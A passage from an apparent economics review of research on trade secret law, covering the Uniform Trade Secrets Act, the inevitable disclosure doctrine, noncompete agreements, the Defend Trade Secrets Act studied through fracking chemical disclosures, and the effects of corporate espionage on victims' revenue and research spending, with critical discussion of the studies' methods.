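Listed companies also disclose information to investors in annual reports and other statements, which competitors can read. Trade secret law can't protect a fact once the company has published it, so stronger protection gives companies more reason to withhold information.

In *The effects of proprietary information on corporate disclosure and transparency*, Glaeser (2018) used companies' annual reports and later lawsuits to measure how much they relied on trade secrets, and used the spread of the UTSA as a source of change in that reliance. Companies that came to rely more on trade secrets disclosed less proprietary information. They partly made up for this by volunteering more information of other kinds, but became less transparent overall.

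Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, found a similar response to the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a court bar an employee from taking a job at a rival if the work would inevitably reveal secrets. After state courts adopted the doctrine, companies revealed less about who their customers were. The effect was stronger in industries where new competitors were more likely to enter, and among companies that depended less on outside finance. Companies that need to raise money probably have to tell investors more.

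### Whether the Act strengthened protection

Png's results depend on the assumption that the UTSA strengthened protection, but some legal scholarship suggests the opposite. Sandeen (2010), in *The Evolution of Trade Secret Law and Why Courts Commit Error*, reconstructed the Act's drafting and found that the drafters worried companies would use exaggerated claims of secrecy to suppress competition. They therefore defined trade secrets and injunctions in ways that limit protection. The Act could have reduced protection in states whose courts had been generous to trade secret owners.

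Png's index can't show such a narrowing in most states, because he scored the earlier case law 0 in 32 of the 44 jurisdictions he lists, and a score of 0 can only rise or stay the same. Taken literally, 0 would mean that owners had no time to sue, so these zeros more likely reflect missing precedents than weak ones. The Act raised the index by an average of 0.51 in those 32 jurisdictions, compared with only 0.22 in the 12 where Png scored the earlier law above 0.

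Some of the zeros look wrong. Png scored Illinois at 0 before the Act, but Schaller (2018) cites a lawyer's 1988 account that Illinois departed from the uniform text in many places to maintain, restore and codify its own common law, which suggests the state already had some protection. An error there would matter because the 38.6% estimate gives extra weight to companies with laboratories in Illinois. The published scores also conflict for Michigan and Nebraska, where Png's table shows the index rising by 0.15 and 0.43 respectively, while Ganglmair and Reimers report no change.

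If the index exaggerates the change in the law, so that every rise of 0.4 was really 0.2, the estimated effect of passing the Act would stay the same, but the effect of each point of protection on research and patents would double. If the errors instead vary randomly from state to state, they probably make the estimates too small. Neither kind of error would turn a rise in patenting into a fall.

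The evidence points against the more serious possibility, that the Act weakened protection overall. If it had, companies should have patented more, especially their processes, but they seem to have patented less. Png also estimated the effects of the six items separately, although he couldn't separate the two that broadened protection, on business use and acquisition, because states always changed them together. Patents fell significantly with those two provisions. The requirement to take precautions and the limits on injunctions had no significant effect.

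When Png replaced the index with a record of whether each state had the Act, he still found 44% fewer patents. That estimate doesn't depend on his scores, but it doesn't show which feature of the Act caused the change. Legislation can make secrecy more attractive even if it gives owners few new rights, because it makes the rules clearer and draws attention to them. Png mentions newspaper coverage of the new statutes, and Ganglmair and Reimers cite a lawyer who attributes part of the growth in trade secret lawsuits to greater awareness. The studies are therefore better evidence of the effect of passing such a statute than of how much research a given increase in legal protection would produce.

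## Court rulings on inevitable disclosure, inventors and corporate finance

The Uniform Trade Secrets Act is most useful to a company after someone has taken a secret, when a rival may already have used it. A departing employee may not need to take files, because much of what the company wants to protect is in the employee's head. The inevitable disclosure doctrine (IDD) lets the company ask a court to block the employee's new job before any secret leaks.

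### PepsiCo v. Redmond

William Redmond managed sports drinks at PepsiCo in the early 1990s. In 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker, whose drinks included Gatorade and Snapple. PepsiCo sued in federal court in Illinois, arguing that Redmond knew its plans for pricing, distribution, packaging and marketing and could not do his new job without using them. Redmond had never signed a noncompete agreement with PepsiCo, and he had agreed with Quaker not to disclose anyone else's secrets. The court still kept him out of the job from December 1994 until May 1995. On appeal, the judges reasoned that he would inevitably rely on PepsiCo's secrets unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information."

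Courts had traditionally applied the inevitable disclosure doctrine to technical secrets. Contigiani and colleagues describe PepsiCo v. Redmond as the turning point that extended it to business plans. The same reasoning covers an engineer who knows which designs failed, since she can't help steering her new employer away from them. But the order against Redmond lasted about five months, so it only delayed Quaker's access to what he knew.

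### Why economists use the rulings

Contigiani and colleagues list state court rulings in favor of the inevitable disclosure doctrine in Illinois (1995), New York and Washington (1997), Utah (1998), Iowa (2002), Delaware (2006) and Pennsylvania (2010). They list rulings against it in nine states, from California in 1944 to Maryland in 2004. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners of trade secrets sue in federal court, leaves each state to decide whether to accept the doctrine, according to the law blog Written Description (2018).

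These rulings have an advantage over statutes as natural experiments because their timing probably has little to do with the plans of other companies in the state. A legislature may strengthen trade secret law because local companies are planning more research and lobby for protection, whereas a court rules because one company sued after an employee changed jobs. However, such lawsuits may be more common in industries where rivals are already competing hard for staff.

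### Inventors produced fewer patents

Contigiani and colleagues followed 353,889 US inventors through patent records from 1976 to 2003. They used difference-in-differences to compare inventors in states that ruled in favor of the doctrine with those in other states. They measured output by counting patents, with more weight on those that later patents cite often, on the assumption that widely cited inventions matter more.

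Inventors' output fell by 4% to 6% two to four years after a ruling in favor of the inevitable disclosure doctrine. The estimate for the fifth year is about as large but not statistically significant, partly because fewer inventors were still in the data. Rulings against the doctrine had no significant effect, which makes sense because they mostly left the law as it was.

The sample is less informative than its size suggests. Only 23,527 inventors experienced a relevant change in the law and remained in the data two years later. The study measures output at least two years after a ruling and its data end in 2003, so Iowa's ruling came too late to affect the estimates, which depend on Illinois, New York, Washington and Utah. Contigiani and colleagues adjust for inventors in the same state having good and bad years together, but the usual correction tends to understate the uncertainty when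 so few states change their law.

The fall persists when they leave out California, whose technology boom might have made other states look bad by comparison. It also persists when they leave out inventors who moved between states, or control for banking reforms and for Png's index of trade secret law. The estimated size of the fall is less stable, growing to between 10% and 15% when they replace the adjustment for each calendar year with a separate trend for each state.

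The results for whole states are harder to believe. Adopting the doctrine appears to reduce a state's citation-weighted patents by roughly a quarter, but so does rejecting it. Contigiani and colleagues don't rely on the estimate for rejections because it varies with the choice of controls. That estimate is also a reason to distrust the one for adoptions, since whatever creates a false effect in one case could create it in the other.

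The inventor data could understate the fall, because each inventor is in the sample only from the year of their first patent to the year of their last. Someone in Illinois who gave up inventing after 1995 would drop out of the data instead of counting as a fall to zero.

### Three explanations for the fall

The first explanation is that companies switched from patents to secrecy. To test this, Contigiani and colleagues separated "discrete" technologies such as chemicals, where a product has few components, from "complex" ones such as electronics. A company that sells a product with hundreds of patented parts can keep a few secret and still have plenty of patents to use against rivals, but a company with a single patent on a product would have none if it chose secrecy. If secrecy explained the whole fall, discrete technologies should have changed little, but their citations per patent fell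 by about 5%, while those for complex technologies hardly fell at all.

This is weak evidence against the switch to secrecy. The test assumes that makers of discrete products rarely switch, but Ganglmair and Reimers found the largest shift away from process patents in fields such as chemicals and pharmaceuticals. The test also adjusts for industry and year but not for lasting differences between states. Patents from states that had rejected the doctrine received about 10% more citations, probably more because those states include California, home of Silicon Valley, than because of any ruling. A similar lasting difference could explain the 5%. Contigiani and colleagues found the same general pattern when they followed individual inventors, but the results were noisier.

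The second explanation is that inventors who can't change jobs encounter fewer new ideas to combine with their own. Contigiani and colleagues measured how unusual each patent's combination of technologies was. They found no significant change after the rulings in either discrete or complex technologies.

They favor the third explanation, that the doctrine weakens inventors' incentives. A good patent shows other employers what its inventor can do, and the inventor can use a competing offer to negotiate better pay. If a court can block a move to a direct rival, the patent is worth less to the inventor. Moves to other industries remain possible, so the theory predicts that inventors will turn to work with broader uses.

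To test this prediction, they scored each patent by how varied the technological fields of the later patents citing it were. A patent scores 0 if all its citations come from one field and 0.75 if they come equally from four. Among inventors in discrete technologies, the average score rose by about 0.03 after a ruling in favor of inevitable disclosure, compared with an average of 0.44 across all inventors. There was no clear change in complex technologies. The result fits the theory, but the study has no data on job offers, pay or effort. Employers might also have chosen broader projects, and Contigiani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't sharply separate the explanations.

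If they are right about incentives, the doctrine lowers p, the chance of theft, in the model from the first section, but also lowers A, the productivity of research. A 5% fall in A would cancel the benefit of cutting expected theft losses from 10% to about 5%. The company would then spend as much on research as before and expect to earn no more from it.

### Mobility, debt and cash

The doctrine can protect secrets only if it keeps people who know them from joining rivals. *Protection of trade secrets and capital structure decisions* (Klasa, Ortiz-Molina and colleagues, 2015) found that workers who were likely to know trade secrets became markedly less likely to move to rival firms under the doctrine. Contigiani and colleagues also found that the inventors they studied changed employers less. Investors seem to have valued the protection, because share prices of firms in the affected states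 rose around the dates of the rulings.

The risk of losing key staff matters to a company's finances because responding to the loss costs money. If a chip designer joins a competitor and helps it launch a similar product a year early, the original employer may need to cut prices or speed up its next design just as its profits are falling. It can't do either if it has already borrowed as much as lenders will allow. Economists call this the "deep pockets" argument, which goes back to Lester Telser in 1966. It implies that a company exposed to leaks should keep some of its borrowing capacity in reserve for an emergency.

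Klasa and colleagues tested this using 16 adoptions of the doctrine and three later reversals between 1977 and 2011. After courts recognized the doctrine, companies based in those states increased their debt ratios by about 5.6%, which would take a company with debts worth 25% of its assets to about 26.4%. The interest margins on their bank loans fell by 5.7%, which suggests that lenders also saw less risk.

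The pattern across companies supports the deep pockets argument. Debt rose more in competitive industries and in those with many managers or graduates, who are more likely to know secrets. The increase was also largest at companies whose staff could leave easily, because large rivals were nearby or because the company didn't offer a traditional pension, which is costly to leave behind.

Cash can serve the same purpose as unused borrowing capacity, so companies that fear leaks should also hold more cash. Klasa and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Haushalter, Klasa and Maxwell, which found that companies were more likely to hold large cash reserves when their investment opportunities were more closely tied to those of their rivals. That study is about competition in general, so it supports the reasoning but does not measure how much cash companies hold because of trade secrets.

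Klasa and colleagues found no effect of the doctrine on research spending, capital investment, acquisitions or advertising, but companies borrowed more and bought back more of their own shares. The fear of losing secrets had apparently limited their borrowing more than their research. The study could still have missed a small effect on research budgets, because a rise of 3%, like the one Png found in some industries after the UTSA, might be hard to detect.

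Other studies disagree about investment. A study in *Labour Economics*, described in ScienceBlog's *Your Boss Is Probably Not Losing Sleep Over Your Trade Secrets*, found that capital investment was 3.5% higher and machinery per worker 5.5% higher after courts adopted the doctrine. Employers may be more willing to buy specialized equipment if the people who know how to use it are less likely to leave.

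Gao, Wang and Yin (2022), in *The Benefits of Trade Secret Legal Protection*, asked whether the doctrine allowed companies to spend less on guarding secrets and more on fixed capacity, such as plants. They found that companies' costs became less responsive to changes in sales, which would happen if a larger share of costs were fixed. But this measure can't show whether companies moved money from security to fixed capacity.

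Smaller companies may benefit most. *Proprietary Knowledge Protection and Product Market Performance* found that the doctrine raised sales growth by 2% relative to unaffected companies, and that the effect was concentrated among small and young firms, which also developed more new products. A startup with one valuable idea has more to lose than a large company with many products when a wealthy competitor hires its chief engineer. An average across listed companies could therefore hide a stronger response among startups.

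### Noncompete agreements

A noncompete agreement requires the employee's consent in advance, but it applies even if the new job wouldn't reveal any secrets. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, the company doesn't need a signed agreement, but it has to persuade a judge that the new job would inevitably reveal its secrets.

Noncompete agreements reduce mobility and seem to reduce patenting. Contigiani and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, which found that inventors changed employers less often after an unexpected change in Michigan's enforcement of the agreements. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined changes in state law between 1991 and 2014 and found that an average-sized increase in enforceability reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the following ten years.

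That is several times the 4% to 6% fall after rulings on inevitable disclosure, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Contigiani and colleagues measured a shorter period and followed only people who patented in at least two different years. They would miss most of the damage if restricting mobility mainly kept people from founding companies or becoming inventors.

*Can You Keep a Secret?*, a study of state bans on noncompete agreements, found that companies filed fewer trade secret claims in the long run after a ban, even though workers changed jobs more often. If companies used trade secret lawsuits as a substitute for noncompete agreements, claims should have risen. Companies seemed to rely on secrecy more after a ban, so the fall wasn't due to their giving up on it. Nor was it due to the loss of lawsuits that combined trade secret and noncompete claims.

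The same study found that companies filed more claims of both kinds after courts endorsed inevitable disclosure, probably because the precedent improved their chances of winning.

### Disagreement over which states adopted the doctrine

The inevitable disclosure doctrine takes many forms, according to Dogan and Slater (2023). The most extreme lets a court block a job because of a mere threat that the employee will use secrets. They argue that even in states that apply the doctrine sparingly, uncertainty about its meaning makes changing jobs riskier and more expensive. Because studies treat each state as either having the doctrine or not, they may miss restrictions on mobility in states they count as lacking it.

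Studies differ widely on when New York adopted inevitable disclosure. In 1911, a court there wrote that the law couldn't make a man who changes employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory." Klasa and colleagues trace the doctrine in New York to a 1919 case brought by Eastman Kodak. Contigiani and colleagues instead date its adoption to 1997 and treat an ambiguous 2003 decision as a reversal. If the earlier date is right, nothing changed for New York's inventors in 1997, and the state shouldn't be counted among the four behind the patent results.

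Klasa and colleagues count 16 adoptions of the doctrine between 1977 and 2011, while Contigiani and colleagues list only seven up to 2010. At least nine are missing from the shorter list. If courts really did adopt the doctrine in those cases, the patent study's comparison group includes inventors who were subject to it, which would usually make the estimated effect too small.

### Bias from staggered dates

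When states change their law at different times, a standard difference-in-differences analysis can compare a state that changes its law with one that already has. Suppose Illinois and Utah would each produce 100 patents a year without the doctrine, and each ruling reduces a state's output by two patents in its first year, four in its second and so on. Between 1997 and 1999, the output of Utah, which adopted the doctrine in 1998, falls from 100 patents to 96. The output of Illinois, which adopted it in 1995, falls from 94 to 90. Since both fall by four patents, the estimated effect of Utah's ruling is zero.

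The standard estimate averages comparisons like this one with valid comparisons to states without the doctrine. If the effect grows over time, as in the example, the average understates it. If the effect fades, Illinois recovers while Utah declines, so the comparison overstates the damage in Utah.

Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, show that if adoption dates are random, the standard method gives an unbiased estimate of a particular weighted average of the effects. That average may put more weight on some states and periods than a policymaker would want. The timing of court rulings is closer to random than that of most legislation, but companies choose when and where to sue.

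The bias is probably small in the patent study because only 6% of its observations come from inventors subject to the doctrine, so most comparisons are with inventors in states that the study counts as lacking it. It could be larger in the debt study, where many more states adopted the doctrine and some, such as New York, had it from the start. Researchers are still studying these rulings, for example in *A renewed examination of how trade secret protection affects innovation* (Li and Wihlborg, 2026).

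One check by Contigiani and colleagues avoids the problem of staggered dates and the dispute over New York. They compared Illinois with seven nearby states that they count as never having adopted the doctrine, including Michigan, Missouri and Wisconsin. Inventors' output in Illinois fell by about 7% relative to those states. Comparing Illinois with a weighted combination of states chosen to match its record before the ruling gave a similar result. But because only one state in these comparisons changed its law, a few bad years at several large Illinois companies could produce the same result.

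Debt ratios rose only after courts adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, and they fell by a similar amount in the states that later reversed it. A long-term increase in borrowing could explain the rise but not the later fall. With only three reversals, though, a coincidence is still possible.

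## The Defend Trade Secrets Act and secret ingredients in fracking wells

Companies don't publish lists of their secrets, so the studies of state law had to infer the effects of secrecy from patents, research budgets and debts. Fracking is one of the few industries where secrets can be counted. Several US states require companies to list the chemicals they pump into each well, except for those that are trade secrets, and the forms show how many ingredients each company withheld. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite used these records to study the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which became law in May 2016.

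### What the Act changed

The DTSA let owners of trade secrets sue under a single federal statute and left state laws in place. Federal courts can award up to triple damages and can order the seizure of property without first warning the accused. Levine and Seaman (2018), in *The DTSA at One*, consider it the largest expansion of the federal role in intellectual property in at least three decades. Trade secret lawsuits in federal district courts rose by 30% after the act passed, according to Cunningham and Kapacinskaite, though owners might otherwise have filed some of them in state courts.

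The Act took effect in every state at once, so no state can serve as an unaffected comparison. But it added more protection where state law was weak. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite therefore used Png's index of state trade secret law to compare three states with weak protection (Arkansas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania) to four with stronger protection (Colorado, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming).

### Counting secrets well by well

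Fracking companies pump fluid into a well at high pressure to crack the surrounding rock and release oil or gas. The fluid is mostly water and sand, with small amounts of chemicals that reduce friction, kill bacteria or prevent corrosion. Service companies such as Halliburton design the fluid, and a better recipe can get more oil or gas out of the same rock. These companies compete for contracts from the producers that own the oil and gas.

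The seven states had about 80% of US fracked wells from 2014 to 2018. The form for one well lists 34 ingredients, 32 by name and two only as friction reducers. To withhold an ingredient's identity, a company typically has to attest that it has kept it confidential, that disclosure would seriously harm its competitive position, and that rivals could not easily identify the chemical themselves.

These rules are meant to stop companies from using the "trade secret" label to hide something else, such as a toxic chemical. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite found little sign of this, since 98.8% of wells listed at least one toxic chemical, and wells with secret ingredients listed as many toxic chemicals as wells without them. But the rules may be weaker in practice. Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2023) report in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* that states exercise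 little or no oversight and that companies have wide discretion over what they call proprietary.

### More wells with secret ingredients

Cunningham and Kapacinskaite's data cover 47,500 wells, about 11% of them in the three states with weak protection. The table shows the raw figures before and after the Act.

| Measure | Weak protection, before | Weak protection, after | Strong protection, before | Strong protection, after |
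|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells with a secret ingredient | 25.2% | 73.2% | 47.4% | 77.4% |
| Average share of ingredients kept secret | 2.2% | 8.4% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Wells with a secret ingredient new to the firm | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The share of wells with a secret ingredient rose by 48 percentage points in the states with weak protection and by 30 in the other four, a difference of 18 points. Adjusting for the service company, the producer, the type of well, the location and the month raises the difference to 22 points. The comparison can't measure the Act's total effect, because some of the 30-point rise in the other four states may also be due to the Act.

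A company might use more secrets because it has less to fear from a leak. Suppose a secret additive adds $50,000 to the value of a well, and a leak would cost its owner $15 million, the damages in one recent fracking case. If each use carries a 0.5% risk of a leak, the expected loss is $75,000, and the company doesn't use the additive. If the Act lowers the risk to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to $30,000 and the company uses it.

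The pattern across wells fits this explanation. The head of one service company told Cunningham and Kapacinskaite that customers take samples of a chemical and ask competitors to match it at a lower price. A company probably trusts its main customers more than those that give it little work. The additional rise in secrecy was 30 points among customers that provided a small share of a service company's business, and a statistically insignificant 2 points among those that provided a larger share. It was also greater in counties with many rival service companies (39 points) than in those with few (19 points).

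The rise was even larger, at 50 points, in states that rarely enforce noncompete agreements, where employees can more easily take secrets to a rival. But this estimate depends on Arkansas alone, the only state in the study with both weak trade secret law and weak enforcement of noncompetes.

### New secrets and secrets from suppliers

The rise in secrecy could come from additives that companies had already developed. To look for new ones, Cunningham and Kapacinskaite divided ingredients into 19 categories by purpose, such as acids and friction reducers, and recorded when a company first used a secret ingredient in each category. The share of wells with such a first use rose by 1 percentage point more in the states with weak protection, from a starting level of 0.1%.

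The relative increase is large, but wells with new secret ingredients are very rare. Only 191 wells in the sample had an ingredient that was new in this sense, and based on the raw percentages, about 25 of those were in the weak-protection states after the Act. The measure also misses a company's second secret acid, and it counts an old additive as new if the company has just bought it from someone else.

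The data don't establish a delay between the Act and the appearance of new secrets. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite argue that new secrets appeared about a year after the Act, as they would if companies needed time to develop them. But their estimate for the first six months is 1.8 points, which is larger than for any later period, though too imprecise to be statistically significant.

After the Act, service companies in the states with weak protection also bought more secret ingredients from outside suppliers. Kapacinskaite's INSEAD Knowledge article *Want More Innovation?* interprets this as a sign that stronger protection led companies to share more secrets. But the purchases don't show that more companies learned how to make the ingredients, because a supplier can sell an additive without revealing what is in it. Underhill and colleagues note that the companies that file the forms often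 don't know the identity of the chemicals their suppliers call proprietary.

Patenting fell after states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, but Cunningham and Kapacinskaite found no sign that fracking companies replaced patents with secrets after the DTSA. Most of these companies rarely patented even before the DTSA, so their patenting couldn't fall much. The companies also didn't become less willing to try new ingredients openly. The chance that a well contained a disclosed ingredient new to the service company rose by about 2 percentage points more in the states with weak trade secret protection.

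### Whether the secrets were useful

Wells with secret ingredients produced 26% more oil (about 96 barrels a day) and 6% more gas in their first 30 days than wells without them. But the best service companies may use more secrets and may work on the best rock. When Cunningham and Kapacinskaite adjusted for the companies involved, the location, the type of well and the month, the difference in oil shrank to 12 barrels a day.

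The Act's effect on output is unclear. Companies that feared leaks may have reserved secret additives for the wells where they helped most, in which case wider use after the Act would lower the average benefit. Or they may have held back their best additives until the Act passed, which would raise it. The advantage in oil output of wells with secret additives grew by an estimated 46 barrels a day after the Act, but this estimate is only marginally significant, and the increase was no greater where the Act added the most protection. For gas, the estimated change is negative and very imprecise.

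### Whether secrecy really rose

In the seven states that Cunningham and Kapacinskaite studied, the share of wells with a secret ingredient rose from 45% before the Act to 77% after it. Other counts of the industry show no comparable jump. Underhill and colleagues found that the share of fracking forms nationwide that withheld at least one chemical rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022, or about one percentage point a year.

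The main reason is probably that the studies define a secret differently. Underhill and colleagues counted an ingredient as secret if the company withheld its registry number, a code that identifies each chemical. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite counted it only if the company withheld both the number and the name. Their stricter rule avoids counting obvious ingredients such as sand as secrets. But it adds a secret when a company that used to write "crystalline silica" without a number now writes "proprietary" without a number, even if the fluid is the same. When Cunningham and Kapacinskaite used the number alone, their results were similar but not always statistically significant.

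They give several reasons to doubt that companies were simply relabeling ingredients. The law doesn't protect information that a company has already published, and competitors could look up the old forms. Secret ingredients also appeared in more categories after the Act, and the number of categories with disclosed ingredients did not fall significantly. These arguments make it unlikely that companies relabeled ingredients they had fully identified before, but they are less convincing for ingredients only partly identified.

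A change in the reporting form adds to the doubt. In April 2016, a month before the Act, the national registry FracFocus introduced a new default format that lists chemicals separately from the products that contain them. This was meant to make recipes harder to copy, giving companies less reason to withhold ingredients. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, found that in the following summer, 76% of forms in the new format withheld something, compared with 93% in the old one. By the end of 2018 the gap had disappeared. Use of the new format varied widely between states, so it could have affected the comparison between weak and strong protection, but the direction of any effect is unclear.

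Secrecy was also rising before the Act. Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* describes a Harvard study of 96,000 forms that found companies had been withholding more information since 2013. The earlier rise is less of a problem for Cunningham and Kapacinskaite, because secrecy followed similar trends in both groups of states before May 2016. But their comparison covers only seven states, so a change in Pennsylvania's gas industry around that time could look like an effect of the Act.

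### Evidence from annual reports

Hussinger (2026), in *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?*, examined a much wider range of industries. She recorded whether 7,590 listed US companies mentioned trade secrets in their annual reports from 2011 to 2023. She compared industries where such mentions were common before the Act with those where they were rare, assuming that the Act mattered more to industries where they were common. Her sample excludes oil and gas extraction, so it does not overlap with the fracking data.

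Mentions of trade secrets increased in services but not in manufacturing. In a service industry where 21% of companies had mentioned them, the estimated rise is about 5 percentage points larger than in an industry where none had. Hussinger found no significant change in patent applications, which agrees with the fracking study. But her estimate is imprecise, and it is compatible with a fall of about 11% in an industry with the same 21% share.

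Hussinger also reports that more companies mentioned trade secrets for the first time after the Act, especially in manufacturing industries that do a lot of research. Her method could produce this result even if the Act had no effect. She dropped each company from this part of the analysis after its first mention, so the companies still in the data in 2016 had not mentioned trade secrets before then, and their rate of first mentions could only stay at zero or rise. The rise would look larger in industries where mentions are common, because more companies there would eventually make one.

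The two studies also differ on where the Act mattered. Hussinger found similar effects in states with and without the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, whereas Cunningham and Kapacinskaite found larger effects where state protection was weak. But Hussinger may have put some companies in the wrong group. She places 38% of them in states without the uniform law, a surprisingly high share given that only three states had not adopted it by 2016.

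A mention of trade secrets in an annual report is also weaker evidence than a secret ingredient in a well, because a lawyer can add the mention in response to a new federal statute even if the company has not changed what it protects or invents.

### From using secrets to paying for research

Neither study shows whether companies spent more on research. The fracking data contain no research budgets. Hussinger used research spending as a control and to pick out research-intensive industries, but did not test whether it changed after the Act.

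Wider use of secrets could encourage research by raising the return on each invention. If an additive costs $2 million to develop and earns $50,000 per well, a company willing to risk using it in only 30 wells would lose $500,000. If stronger protection led the company to use it in 60 wells, it would make $1 million. But the company could also respond by using its existing additives in more wells and developing nothing new. The 22-point rise is compatible with either response, and the 25 or so wells with new kinds of secrets are too few to show which was more common.

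Cunningham and Kapacinskaite expect their findings to apply best to industries where products are hard to reverse engineer, technology changes quickly and companies don't patent by default. Whether a company has to expose its secrets to customers seems at least as important. A fracking company has to use its secret ingredients at a customer's well, and the additional rise in secrecy appeared only in work for customers that gave the company little business. A manufacturer can use a secret process in its own factory without showing it to customers, so a stronger law would probably change its behavior less.

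## Research spending at firms that were victims of espionage

Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied US companies that were targets of foreign espionage and estimate that the victims' revenue fell by about 40% within five years. The companies' research spending also seems to have fallen, though the evidence for this is weaker. The study found little observable change in how they organized their research.

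### The thefts and the comparison

Kao and Tadepalli used court filings, government press releases, news reports and announcements by cybersecurity companies to identify 164 attempted thefts between 1995 and 2024. They included thefts of confidential business information as well as technology, but excluded cases that involved only customer data. In one case, the head of operations at a Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler company, gave Orbit's pricing strategy to a local competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit. Chinese companies or institutions were the suspected beneficiaries of 79% of the attempts.

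In 126 attempts, the thief delivered the information to someone who could use it. The other 38 failed, usually because someone caught the thief in time. A technical director at the paint company Valspar copied its secrets onto a thumb drive before taking a job at a Japanese competitor's office in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could hand them over.

The study identifies 142 target companies. Of these, 108 were listed on a stock exchange at some point or belonged to a listed company, so their accounts are public. In over half the cases, the target was one of the three largest listed companies in its industry. Semiconductor makers were the most frequent targets.

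Kao and Tadepalli compared each victim with other companies in the same industry and year. If a victim's revenue stayed at $10 billion for five years while its competitors' revenue grew by 25%, they would count a 20% fall, because the victim's revenue would have reached $12.5 billion if it had kept pace.

Some of the competitors used for comparison may have lost secrets too. In a 2011 report, the security company McAfee claimed that every sizable company with valuable secrets had been hacked or soon would be. If many of these competitors were unknowing victims, the estimates would understate the harm.

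### The fall in revenue and research

The 40% figure is approximate, and the fall after five years could be closer to a third, because Kao and Tadepalli don't say whether they converted the figure from logarithms. They measure revenue and research in logarithms, and a fall of 0.40 in the logarithm of revenue is a fall of 33%, because e^(−0.4) is 0.67. A 40% fall in revenue would appear as a fall of 0.51.

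The paper's summary reports a 40% fall in both revenue and research, but the main text describes the fall in research as more gradual and noisier. The average falls over all the years after a theft are smaller. The table converts these averages to percentages, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | After a successful theft | After a failed theft |
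|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −24% (−35% to −11%) | −5% (−24% to +20%) |
| Research spending | −16% (−32% to +4%) | 0% (−22% to +28%) |
| Total assets | −15% (−28% to +1%) | −2% (−23% to +25%) |
| Intangible assets | −31% (−50% to −4%) | −4% (−43% to +60%) |

The average fall in research spending is not statistically significant. This average includes the first years after a theft, when victims had barely cut spending, so a larger fall later is possible. But fewer companies contribute to the later estimates, since the most recent victims have not yet reached their fifth year after the theft. Because zero has no logarithm, measuring spending in logarithms also leaves out any company that stops research altogether, which would make the estimated fall too small.

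Profit margins did not change noticeably, so earnings probably fell by about the same percentage as revenue. The average loss of 24% is measured against a company's total revenue, including sales of products unrelated to the theft, while the 20% in the first section's running example applies only to earnings from the stolen research. If half of a victim's revenue came from products that used the stolen secret, a 24% fall in total revenue would mean a 48% fall for those products.

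### Failed thefts as a test

The victims might have declined even without the theft. Spies may target companies whose markets Chinese producers are already entering, and David Autor and his co-authors found that competition from Chinese imports alone reduced the sales, research spending and patents of American manufacturers. Comparing victims with other companies in the same industry removes the decline they share, but import competition may hurt the industry leader more than the rest.

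If the victims of successful thefts were going to decline anyway, companies that stopped a thief should have declined too, because they had attracted the same kind of spy but kept their secrets. After failed thefts, revenue fell by a statistically insignificant 5%, and research spending did not change.

Kao and Tadepalli report a highly significant difference in revenue between successful and failed thefts, with a p-value of 0.003. For research spending, the p-value is 0.27. The test can't show that the theft caused the fall in research, because a difference at least as large as the one they found would appear more than a quarter of the time even if losing the secret had no effect.

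Even the revenue result may be weaker than it looks. If the errors in the two revenue estimates are independent, the published standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.11. A p-value of 0.003 would require a correlation of about 0.76 between the errors. Such a high correlation is hard to explain when the estimates come from different targets, although both use the same comparison companies.

The test also assumes that the companies that stopped a theft were otherwise like those that didn't. Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge that a company with poor security may also be more likely to decline for other reasons. They found no statistically significant differences between the two groups before the thefts, but the groups are so small that even large differences might not be significant. The typical victim of a successful theft had about 80% more revenue than the typical target of a failed one.

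Successful and failed thefts may also be discovered in different ways. A company may discover a failed theft when it catches an employee with a thumb drive, but a successful one only when a competitor launches a copy and takes its customers. Successful thefts that did little damage would then be missing from the data, and estimates of the average harm from successful thefts would be too high.

### Why victims may have cut research

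Revenue fell only at firms that claimed above-median damages. Kao and Tadepalli see this as evidence that the loss of an important technology caused the fall. But companies calculate these claims themselves, and a company that lost sales for another reason could also claim more.

Revenue fell most in industries that spend little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that these industries depend on a few established technologies, whereas in a fast-moving industry a stolen design would soon be out of date anyway. For example, if a secret is worth $100 million a year to its owner and new products will replace it in two years, a theft costs at most $200 million. If the secret would have lasted ten years, the loss could reach $1 billion. They acknowledge that companies in industries that spend little on research may also have thinner margins or be less able to make up for the loss with new inventions.

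Victims' research spending fell only in less concentrated industries, where many companies share the market. In concentrated industries, victims lost revenue but kept up their research, perhaps because they still earned enough to pay for it. If so, the victims that cut research did so because they ran short of money. Leaders in concentrated industries may also have kept investing because the theft turned a distant competitor into a close one. However, the estimate for all victims is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and splitting them into two groups makes the comparison even less reliable.

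Kao and Tadepalli interpret the fall in research as support for Schumpeter's prediction that companies innovate less when they expect to keep less of the profit. But the victims may have been following a budget rule, such as spending a tenth of revenue on research. Based on the averages in the table, a company with $1 billion in revenue and a $100 million research budget would end up with $759 million in revenue and an $84 million research budget. Its research spending would rise from 10% to 11% of revenue.

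Fear of another theft seems a less likely reason for the cuts. After a failed attempt, a company knows that it is a target but has lost no secrets, so if fear were the main reason, targets of failed attempts should have cut research too. On average they didn't, but the estimate is compatible with a cut of up to 22%, and a company that catches a thief may also feel reassured that its security works.

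### Exports of the targeted industries

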